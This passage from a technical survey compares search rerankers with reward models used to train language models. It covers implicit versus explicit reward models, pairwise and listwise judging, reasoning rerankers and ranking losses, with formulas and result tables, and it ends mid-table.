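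The cross-encoder did not beat GTR on every dataset. On ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument to a given argument, it scored 38.0 and the largest GTR scored 54.0. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages are those that answer a question, so a model trained on it may learn the wrong relationship for finding counterarguments. Reward models could fail in the same way when the criteria for a good response change along with the topic.

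Later work on size has been more precise but narrower. Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, trained cross-encoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on MS MARCO. They found that nDCG@10 follows a curve with diminishing returns:

quality = a − b · M^(−c)

where M is the number of parameters and a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. Using only models of up to 150 million parameters, they predicted the scores of the 400-million and 1-billion models with average errors between 0.009 and 0.024. Their fitted curves also favor spending most of any extra computation on more training data instead of a larger model.

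Both results come from web search queries like those in the training data, and Rosa and colleagues found that model size matters least on such queries. A developer who followed the advice on computation might therefore choose a model too small for unfamiliar text. A developer could make the same mistake by choosing a reward model's size based on its accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training set.

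### Changing only the last step

A cross-encoder normally computes its score from one vector. Zhang, Li and Lin (2023) tested whether the vectors for the other tokens could help, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Rerankers with Contextualized Late Interaction*. They added a second term to the score:

s(q, d) = w · T(q, d) + Σᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the usual cross-encoder score. For the second, the model finds the largest dot product between the vector of each query token i and the vector of any document token j, then adds up these maximums. The vectors come from a network that has processed the query and document together, whereas an ordinary late-interaction model encodes them separately.

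With the smallest of three backbones, the change raised the average nDCG@10 on 13 BEIR datasets from 46.7 to 49.1, while the MS MARCO score rose only from 39.0 to 39.2. With the largest, the BEIR average rose from 50.7 to 52.4. The gain was similar for candidates from nine first-stage retrievers and tended to be larger for longer queries.

However, the extra term's average gain comes mostly from fixing a conspicuous failure on one dataset, ArguAna. Without ArguAna, the gain shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.0 for the smallest backbone and from 1.7 to 0.2 for the largest. Still, the result shows that the last step can affect generalization even when the network already processes both texts together and accuracy on familiar data stays the same.

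### Two ways to read out a reward

Explicit and implicit reward models also differ only in the last step. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, training both types from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

An explicit reward model applies its added scoring layer, a learned vector u, to the network's vector h for the prompt x and the whole response y:

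r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score depends on how much more probable the response has become during training:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

As in the penalty for policy training, π_ref is the frozen copy of the model and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this score to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If training makes a response ten times as probable, its score rises by β · ln 10, or about 2.3β. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each token's probability depends on a fixed vector for that token.

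Earlier studies had found that implicit models are often less accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. One proposed explanation was that their task is harder, because raising the score of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write it, and for many problems finding an answer is harder than checking one.

### Checking answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be hard to find. Each prompt described a network with ten points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the same points in an order that didn't form one.

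After training on 1,000 examples, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of test pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. But when the implicit model wrote one route for each graph, none were valid, even for graphs in its training data.

This is possible because the score depends on a ratio. If the probability of a valid route rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its score rises by β · ln 1000, or 6.9β. That can be enough to rank the valid route above an invalid one, although the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers increases by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). So having to generate answers doesn't explain why implicit models are less accurate.

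### Why synonyms can lose points

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its vector lines up better with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through that vector. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain too.

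For an implicit model, the calculation runs over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response:

1. Take the dot product of the vectors for the text that comes before each token.
2. Multiply it by a coefficient ρ that depends on the tokens themselves.
3. Add up the results for the chosen response and subtract those for the rejected one.

For tokens a and b, the coefficient is

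ρ = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the products of each token's probabilities in the two places.

Suppose that in both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen and new responses both have "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new one has "sure" instead, ρ is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. When the preceding texts have similar vectors, training on "yes" therefore lowers the score of "sure", although the two mean the same thing. Synonyms are especially likely to have a negative ρ because the model divides probability between words that could replace each other. By the same reasoning, training can raise the score of a paraphrase of a rejected response.

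Razin and colleagues proved that when every response is a single token, an implicit model is at most 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that weren't in the training data, because training leaves the relative scores of those tokens unchanged. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the network's vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

They then dropped these assumptions and trained whole models to prefer agreement with a statement. The chosen responses were phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were like "My judgement: no". Both the explicit and implicit models learned the training phrases perfectly. On new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" against "I lean toward nope", the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models consistently preferred the wrong answer when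 the wording changed.

### Results across six language models

The main experiments used ordinary preference data and six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each type of reward model three times per language model, giving 18 comparisons on each test. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The table shows average pairwise accuracy.

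| Test data | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Math-trained, explicit | Math-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
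| RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback test, all 18 on the paraphrased version, and most on the translations. Both types had ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so a worse fit to the training data doesn't explain the implicit models' losses.

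The results were different for math and code, where chat-trained implicit models beat explicit ones by 22 points on RewardBench's math pairs and by nearly 8 on its code pairs. After math training, implicit models led by almost 14 points on code. Razin and colleagues don't explain these advantages. The math advantage may not extend beyond RewardBench, because the two types tied on RewardMATH after chat training, but the code advantage appeared with both kinds of training data.

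For the models trained on math, the gap between explicit and implicit models depended on how the test data differed from the training data. On RewardBench's math pairs, which were close to the training data in subject but different in form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones scored near chance. On general chat, both types scored at or below chance, so training on 1,000 math pairs evidently taught neither type much about chat.

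Razin and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they built an explicit model that averaged the vectors for all the response tokens and an implicit one without the frozen copy in its formula. It also remained when they changed the learning rate and β. Bad paraphrases didn't cause it either, since 39 of the 40 that they checked by hand kept the original meaning. Like explicit models, models that score a response by the probability of answering "yes" when asked if it is good held up better under rewording than implicit models did.

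The training sets were small, though. Larger ones would include more ways of saying the same thing, which might narrow the gap. But in Zhou and Li's *RMGAP*, which tested models that developers had trained for actual use, the implicit model also did worse, picking the intended response out of four 31.07% of the time, compared with 42.06% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model of the same size. The two had different training data, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

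For policy training, sensitivity to wording is a serious drawback, because the policy's phrasing changes as it learns. Explicit models also score the two responses in a pair further apart. After chat training, the average gap on UltraFeedback was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by Razin and others found that larger gaps make it easier for reinforcement learning to improve the policy.

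### Does the search analogy predict this?

Jin and colleagues map reward models to cross-encoders and policies to bi-encoders. An implicit reward model takes its score from a policy's probabilities, so it would count as a bi-encoder. Rosa and colleagues' results would then suggest that implicit reward models should roughly match explicit ones on familiar data but fall behind on new subjects.

Razin and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what the analogy predicts. After chat training, implicit models were 10.6 points worse on familiar data and 9.9 points better on average across the math and code tests. The analogy correctly predicts only that implicit models do worse on paraphrases and translations, but for the wrong reason. Cross-encoders do better in search because the query and document can interact inside the network, but in both types of reward model, every response token can already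 draw on the whole prompt through attention.

The true counterpart of a bi-encoder would be a reward model that encodes the prompt and response separately. Developers have little reason to build one, because a policy generates new responses to each prompt, which leaves nothing to encode ahead of time.

The late-interaction reranker is a better parallel, since it also changes only the last step. Adding a score based on individual tokens improved its generalization, but that score depends little on exact word matches. Its token vectors depend on context, and Zhang and colleagues found that the BEIR average fell only from 49.1 to 48.9 when they excluded matches between identical words. An implicit reward model compares the context with one fixed vector per vocabulary token, which is why "yes" and "sure" compete. The explicit model that averaged the vectors for all the response tokens kept its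 advantage on reworded text. A reward model can therefore use information from every token without hurting generalization, as long as its score isn't tied to the exact words.

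## Does comparing candidates side by side, or reasoning first, help?

Most of the models discussed so far score one candidate at a time. A model can also read several candidates together and choose between them, or write out its reasoning before it decides. In search, reading candidates together helps a little. Reward models that compare responses do much better on unfamiliar data, although the tests changed other things besides the number of responses the model reads. Written reasoning made rerankers worse in the best-controlled test, but it seems to help reward models, especially in math.

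### Learning from a list and reading a list

"Listwise" can refer to the training loss or to the model's input. A listwise loss uses the scores of a whole list during training, but the model still scores each candidate separately. With joint input, the model reads several candidates at once, so its rating of one can depend on the others.

Reading candidates together and being rewarded for how they rank in a list are separate design choices. In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a reranker according to where each document ranked in a list, but the reranker reads only one document at a time. A model that reads two responses together can instead learn from ordinary preference pairs.

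Putting the candidates in the same input gives the model information that no loss can supply. Suppose one response gives 17 × 24 as 408 and another gives 418. At least one must be wrong, and a model with both in its input can look for the step where they diverge. If it has only the second response, it has to find the mistake without that comparison.

### Rerankers that read several documents

*RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the main kinds of reranker using one software package. duoT5 reads the query with two documents, judges which is more relevant, and combines the results from many pairs into a score for each document. RankGPT prompts a general language model with the query and a numbered list of passages to produce an order such as [3] > [1] > [2]. RankZephyr is an open model that learned the same task from about 40,000 queries whose passages GPT-4 had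 ranked.

A hundred passages may not fit in one prompt, so RankGPT and RankZephyr use a sliding window, typically of 20 passages with a step of 10:

1. The model orders passages 81 to 100.
2. The window moves up ten places, and the model orders passages 71 to 90, which now include the best ten from the first window.
3. The window keeps moving up until the model has ordered passages 1 to 20.

This takes nine calls. A passage that starts in 95th place can reach first, but each step carries only ten passages forward, so one pass determines only the top ten.

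Comparing candidates side by side helped only a little. Averaged over five years of TREC queries, nDCG@10 (out of 100) was 60.4 for monoT5, which scores each passage alone, and 61.8 for duoT5, which compares passages in pairs. Among listwise models, RankZephyr scored 62.1, RankGPT with GPT-4o-mini scored 61.1, and the earlier RankVicuna scored 56.1. These are single runs, and only monoT5 and duoT5 are closely related models.

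Models that write out a ranking can also get the format wrong. Only 63.4% of GPT-4o-mini's rankings were usable as written, and most of the others left passages out. The software put the missing passages at the end in their original order. RankZephyr, which was trained on the format, made almost no such errors.

### Reward models that name the better response

The counterpart of duoT5 is a generative reward model that takes a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of each letter indicates the model's confidence in that choice. But such models can favor a response because of whether it comes first or second.

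Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, correct for this by asking twice. To score a response y, they compare it with a reference response y_ref in both orders:

r(x, y) = ½ · [ P("A" | x, y, y_ref) + P("B" | x, y_ref, y) ]

Position bias can be reduced by showing the model both orders and averaging the probabilities it gives response y. If the model always gives the first response a probability of 0.9, regardless of content, y gets (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, and the bias cancels out. If y gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its score is 0.65. Averaging doubles the computation and is harder to apply to longer lists, since even four responses have 24 possible orders.

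Small language models without special training are poor judges in any format. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The models averaged 17.3% when rating responses separately, 19.7% when comparing pairs and 21.0% when ranking all four together. Random guessing would score 25%. Ranking all four together did best despite severe position bias.

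### The cost of choosing among 16 responses

A knockout among 16 responses takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 calls, while comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. The table also counts how many responses the model processes, since a call with two responses takes more compute than a call with one.

| Method | Calls | Responses read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each alone | 16 | 16 | A score for each |
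| All pairs, one order | 120 | 240 | A win count for each |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 480 | A win count for each |
| Knockout, one order | 15 | 30 | The winner only |
| Knockout, both orders | 30 | 60 | The winner only |
| Whole list at once | 1 | 16 | A full ranking |

Wang and colleagues also describe a linear search, which compares the best response so far with each remaining one in turn. Like a knockout, it takes 15 comparisons, but it is more likely to discard the best response overall. Suppose the model picks that response in 90% of the comparisons that include it, with independent errors. In a knockout, the response has to win four comparisons, so it is selected 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. In a linear search, it has to win between one and 15, depending on where it starts, and it is selected only 46% of the time on average.

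Policy training needs a score for every response, not just the winner, which is all best-of-N needs. For this, Wang and colleagues compare each response with a single reference, the policy's own most likely response. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, instead give their reward model the whole list and a written principle for what to reward, and it scores every response in one call. When they split the training lists into pairs, accuracy on their benchmark for following such principles fell from 81.9% to 73.2%.

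### Verdicts that go in circles

A model that compares responses in pairs can produce preference cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which can't happen when a model scores each response alone. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models compared every pair among four responses. At least one cycle appeared in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

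Groups of people can produce cycles without anyone making a mistake, but Liu and colleagues treat a single judge's cycles as mostly random error. Their repair looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and drops the verdicts that contradict it. Suppose a judge gives these six:

- A beats B and C.
- B beats C and D.
- C beats D.
- D beats A.

A and B each have a score of +1, counting wins minus losses, and C and D each have −1, so there are two ties. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only D's win over A. Without that verdict, the scores become +2, +1, −1 and −2, and the ties disappear. For larger groups, finding the best ranking can take too long, so the researchers use a fast approximation.

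The repair can't help when three responses form a cycle and nothing else distinguishes them, because each of the three verdicts is equally suspect. Dropping a verdict would also be wrong if the cycle arose because each pair really does bring out different qualities. Repeating the comparisons would help separate this case from random error, since random errors should change from one run to the next.

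The benefit for policy training was modest. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts from Qwen3-32B and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The trained model scored 52.9 with the repair, 52.0 with Elo ratings (a chess-style method of turning wins into scores) and 51.6 with simple win rates, each with an uncertainty of about one point. But the repair had the best average rank over seven measures, and it takes less than a millisecond per group.

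### GRAM: a matched comparison

Wang and colleagues trained explicit and generative reward models on the same 400,000 preference pairs, starting from the same Llama models. The explicit model scored each response alone and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative model read both responses and learned to predict the letter of the better one. The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on two out-of-domain benchmarks.

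| Reward model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Explicit with text loss, 8B | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM, 8B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Explicit, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Explicit with text loss, 3B | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| GRAM, 3B | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

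The plain generative models were 2.5 to 3 points worse than the explicit ones on familiar data but about 6 points better on RewardBench, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have picked the wrong design.

Joint input may not be the reason, because the generative model also keeps the language model's original output layer, while the explicit model has to learn a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss makes it easy to overfit, and that having to process an instruction and two responses helps by making training harder. The "text loss" rows partly test this, because the explicit reward model in those rows was also trained on ordinary text generation. With 8 billion parameters, this closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench without any joint input, but with 3 billion it made the model worse. A cleaner test would compare two generative models, one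 given a single response and the other given both.

GRAM adds two steps to the generative model. First, the model learns to write both responses to a prompt, without labels showing which is better. This stage used the same 400,000 pairs, so GRAM's advantage doesn't come from extra text. Skipping it lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points.

Second, GRAM uses label smoothing, which tells the model to put a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 on the correct letter. If d is the correct letter's raw score minus the other's, and ε is 0.1, the loss is

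−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ) + ε · d

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalizes large gaps between the scores. The two balance when the gap d is ln 9, or about 2.2, so training stops pushing the scores apart beyond that point. Removing label smoothing from the 3B model lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 83.6% to 82.1%.

GRAM also adapted to new tasks with few labels. After training on 3,000 pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each of several reward models and had GPT-4 compare the results with a fixed baseline. The policy won 5.3% of comparisons when trained with the explicit model with text loss, 6.8% with the plain generative model and 12.6% with GRAM.

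A successor, *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), has the reward model write out reasoning before its verdict. The researchers first trained a separate model to explain why a given label was right, using about 40,500 examples with written reasons. That model then wrote reasons for a million labeled pairs, and for 1.5 million unlabeled pairs where the reward model had supplied the verdicts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, GRAM-R² beat a standard explicit model by 10.1 points on the RM-Bench benchmark, and a standard generative model by 6.9. The extra data may account for some of that gain.

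### Reasoning made rerankers worse

In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by training pairs of rerankers on the same 386,000 examples from MS MARCO. In each pair, one reranker answered "true" or "false" immediately, and the other first wrote out its reasoning, as it had learned to do from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both used the probability of "true" as the score. The researchers also switched off the reasoning reranker's reasoning by inserting a sentence that said it had finished thinking. The table gives average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

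| Reranker | MS MARCO queries | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3B | 61.5 | 24.6 |
| Reasoning, 3B | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| Reasoning switched off, 3B | 58.3 | 23.4 |
| Standard, 7B | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Reasoning switched off, 7B | 58.8 | 30.8 |

The standard reranker outperformed the reasoning reranker even on BRIGHT, whose queries are meant to require reasoning. Reasoning pushed the scores to the extremes. For the query "how to help a jammed finger", one passage compared jammed and broken fingers and mentioned a splint. The reasoning reranker's output described the passage as "somewhat relevant", but its final answer had to be true or false. The answer was true, and the passage scored 0.999. The standard reranker gave it 0.374.

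When many passages score 0.999, the reranker can't put them in a useful order. At 7B, the reasoning reranker classified passages as relevant or irrelevant more precisely than with reasoning switched off, but ranked them worse. Averaging its scores over eight runs restored some of the intermediate scores and raised nDCG@10 by 1.8 points on MS MARCO queries and 2.9 on BRIGHT. It still didn't beat the standard reranker, which needs only one short run.

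Finer scores also help. Cai and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B score documents without further training. Switching from yes-or-no answers to a 0-to-10 scale raised its nDCG@10 from 20.8 to 23.2 on BRIGHT and from 60.9 to 66.1 on TREC queries. Their ERank models use the same scale and multiply the chosen score by its probability, so an 8 with 90% probability counts as 7.2. But Cai and colleagues didn't train a version without reasoning, so their results don't refute those of Jedidi and colleagues.

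ERank also shows that reading documents together isn't essential for hard queries. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 22.7 on BRIGHT, compared with 17.4 for Rearank-7B, a reasoning reranker that reads documents in lists. Rearank scored higher on TREC queries, 72.5 to 68.9. Their training data differed, and ERank's included many queries that need reasoning. ERank was about six times as fast because it can score all the documents in parallel.

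Rerankers that read lists can also waste reasoning. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) describes one that kept revisiting decisions it had already made, then returned to its first ranking. The remedy was to train the reranker on its own shorter chains of reasoning.

### Reasoning seems to help reward models

Yu and colleagues also switched off reasoning in a trained model, RewardAnything, and got the opposite result. Its accuracy on their benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, with drops of 14.3 points in math and about 7 in chat.

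They also compared published reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. In the hard pairs, the incorrect response is longer and better formatted. The table shows three models of similar size. Skywork is the only one that doesn't reason.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Chat | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 52.6% | 69.3% | 62.1% | 96.0% |
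| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 75.9% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 89.4% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

RM-R1 beat Skywork by 21.8 points in math but lost by 5.3 in chat and 10.7 in safety. These models differ in training data and base model, so reasoning may not explain all of the differences in scores. All the models also received an instruction to put accuracy ahead of style, which is what the hard pairs test, but only RewardAnything had been trained to follow such principles.

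### Does difficulty explain the disagreement?

Difficulty explains part of it. Reasoning helps reward models most on math, presumably because checking an answer can take several steps. Search shows a trace of the same pattern. At 7B, reasoning improved results on only one of BRIGHT's 12 datasets, a set of competition math problems. But difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because switching off the 7B reranker's reasoning helped more on BRIGHT's harder queries than on ordinary ones. Its score rose by 3.0 points on BRIGHT, about twice the gain on MS MARCO.

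The form of the answer probably matters too. Jedidi and colleagues' reranker orders 100 passages by judging each one separately as true or false, so extreme scores create near-ties. RM-R1 only has to pick the better of two responses, so extreme confidence does no harm. RewardAnything scores a whole list of responses at once, so it can give a fairly good response a lower score than a very good one.

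The results could differ for larger models, since Jedidi and colleagues trained none above 7 billion parameters. However, their standard 7B reranker matched or beat the published BRIGHT results of similar reasoning rerankers with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The search result is therefore most relevant to reward models that reason about one response and then give a yes-or-no verdict. Extreme scores could be even more harmful in policy training than in search. Many training methods divide the score differences within a group of responses by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.9990, 0.9991, 0.9992 and 0.9991 would then have practically the same effect as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the policy would learn from differences that may be only noise.

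## Which training losses generalize best in search?

In search, losses that compare several candidates generalize better than losses that treat each candidate separately. A reranker can learn from such a comparison even if it scores one candidate at a time. It is less clear whether comparing long lists works better than comparing pairs. Which wrong candidates the reranker trains on seems to matter about as much as the loss. A stronger model's scores can also be better training targets than human labels.

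Scores in this section are nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1, unless stated otherwise.

### Seven losses

In the formulas below, s₊ is the reranker's score for a relevant document and s₋ its score for an irrelevant one. The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns a score into a probability. In the last row, t₊ and t₋ are the scores that a stronger model, the teacher, gives the same two documents.

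| Loss | Looks at | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | one document | −log σ(s₊) if relevant, −log(1 − σ(s₋)) if not |
| Hinge | a pair | max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋)) |
| RankNet | a pair | log(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋))) |
| InfoNCE | a list | −log( exp(s₊) / sum of exp(s) over the list ) |
| ListMLE | an ordered list | −Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ) |
| LambdaRank | a pair and its places in the list | RankNet × the change in nDCG if the two swapped places |
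| MarginMSE | a pair and a teacher | ( (s₊ − s₋) − (t₊ − t₋) )² |

Binary cross-entropy trains the model to judge each document separately as relevant or not, as in Nogueira and Cho's first BERT reranker. Hinge loss falls to zero once the relevant document scores one point higher than the irrelevant one, while RankNet loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but by less and less. For a single pair, RankNet loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for reward models.

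InfoNCE is another name for the softmax loss on a list with one relevant document. ListNet, an older listwise loss, reduces to the same formula in that case. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) introduced ListMLE, which uses a complete ranking of the documents instead of a single relevant one. It applies the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing the best document from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on.

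MS MARCO rarely provides a full ranking of a query's passages, because all the unlabeled ones tie. TensorFlow's ranking library breaks ties at random when it computes ListMLE, so a reranker trained with it on MS MARCO would learn a mostly random order.

### One list under each loss

Suppose a reranker gives documents A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and this is the correct order. The losses are:

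- InfoNCE, with A as the relevant document: A's share is 7.389 / 11.475 = 0.644, so the loss is 0.44.
- ListMLE: the first choice costs 0.44, as above. Choosing B from the remaining three costs 0.41, and choosing C over D costs 0.31. The total is 1.16.
- RankNet over all six pairs: three pairs are one point apart and cost 0.313 each, two are two points apart and cost 0.127 each, and one is three points apart and costs 0.049. The total is 1.24.
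- Hinge: every pair is at least one point apart, so the loss is zero.

These totals aren't comparable. Training depends on the gradient, which determines how strongly each score moves and in which direction. In the table, a plus sign means that training raises the score. For LambdaRank, the documents have grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Loss | Labels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | A relevant | +0.12 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
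| Hinge | A relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InfoNCE | A relevant | +0.36 | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| RankNet | full order | +0.44 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| ListMLE | full order | +0.36 | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| LambdaRank | grades | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Binary cross-entropy mainly lowers B, even though B is already below A, because it pushes the scores of irrelevant documents well below zero. Subtracting 1.5 from all four scores would cut this loss from 2.45 to 1.23 without changing the order or any of the other losses. Pointwise training therefore partly adjusts the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking. That may be one reason it generalizes worse, since the right level for web pages could be wrong for medical papers.

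InfoNCE lowers B's score about seven times as strongly as D's, so it concentrates on the highest-scoring irrelevant document. When given the full order, RankNet and ListMLE move the scores of the first and last documents most, even though D is already last and few users would look at it.

### Giving more weight to the top

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains why this is a problem for search. In a list with relevant pages only in 1st and 15th place, 13 irrelevant pages rank above the second relevant one, so 13 pairs are in the wrong order. If the first relevant page drops to 4th place and the second rises to 10th, the number of wrong pairs falls to 3 + 8 = 11. RankNet's loss roughly counts these errors, so it can fall with this change. But nDCG over the whole list drops from 0.77 to 0.44, because the top result is no longer relevant.

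Gradient descent can't optimize nDCG directly. A small change in a document's score usually doesn't change the order, so nDCG stays the same and its gradient is zero. LambdaRank avoids this by sorting the documents first, then multiplying RankNet's gradient for each pair by the amount nDCG would change if those two documents swapped places. In the four-document example, swapping A and D would change nDCG by 0.42, and swapping C and D would change it by 0.007. LambdaRank therefore gives almost no weight to the order of C and D, and it raises only A's score.

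According to Burges, an ensemble of rankers that combined LambdaRank's gradients with decision trees won a track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition. Those rankers took numerical features as input rather than text. The main comparisons of losses for pretrained rerankers leave out both LambdaRank and ListMLE, so they don't show how well either generalizes to unfamiliar text.

Some developers use such losses anyway. IBM trained the reranker in *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) with a version of ListMLE that gives more weight to the top ranks. To get an ordered list, IBM used another reranker to sort the hard negatives, which are wrong candidates that are hard to tell from right ones. The trained reranker averaged 0.554 on BEIR, slightly behind another model of the same size at 0.561. IBM didn't train a version with a different loss, so the result is weak evidence about ListMLE.

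### An early result from RankT5

Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *RankT5*, compared losses on rerankers built from the language model T5. Each training list had one relevant MS MARCO passage and 35 others drawn at random from the top 1,000 search results. They tested two of the rerankers on 15 BEIR datasets. The one trained with softmax loss averaged 0.524, which they report as a gain of 2.1 percentage points over pointwise training.

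Softmax scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets. On the three biomedical ones, whose vocabulary differs most from that of web pages, it gained 0.046 on average. But about a third of the total gain came from ArguAna, the dataset of counterarguments that also had an outsized effect on the late-interaction results. The average gain on the other 14 datasets is about 0.014.

On familiar data, softmax's advantage over pointwise training stayed about the same as models grew to 3 billion parameters. List length mattered more, because softmax needed at least 20 to 30 documents per list to beat the pointwise loss.

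RankNet, a pairwise loss, did about as well as the pointwise loss on MS MARCO (mean reciprocal rank of 0.421 versus 0.422) and better on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions answered from Wikipedia (0.560 versus 0.544). Zhuang and colleagues didn't test the pairwise reranker on unfamiliar data.

### A comparison of 162 training runs

Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*. They trained nine pretrained networks, or backbones (17 million to 184 million parameters), on MS MARCO. They used six losses per backbone and three random seeds per loss, for a total of 162 runs. Every reranker then sorted the same 1,000 candidates per query.

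Binary cross-entropy, hinge and InfoNCE used human labels. The other three losses used distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger teacher model. MarginMSE's teacher was a group of three cross-encoders that scored passages. DistillRankNet and ADR-MSE used RankZephyr, the language model that puts lists of passages in order. DistillRankNet applies the RankNet loss to every pair of passages in RankZephyr's order. ADR-MSE penalizes the squared difference between the rank the trained model gives a passage and the rank RankZephyr gave it, with more weight near the top.

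The table gives each loss's average rank among the six losses, where 1 is best, across all backbones and three groups of tests. The other columns show scores averaged over the nine backbones.

| Loss | Average rank | MS MARCO | BEIR | LoTTE | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.57 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.530 | 0.458 |
| MarginMSE | 2.80 | 0.450 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.458 |
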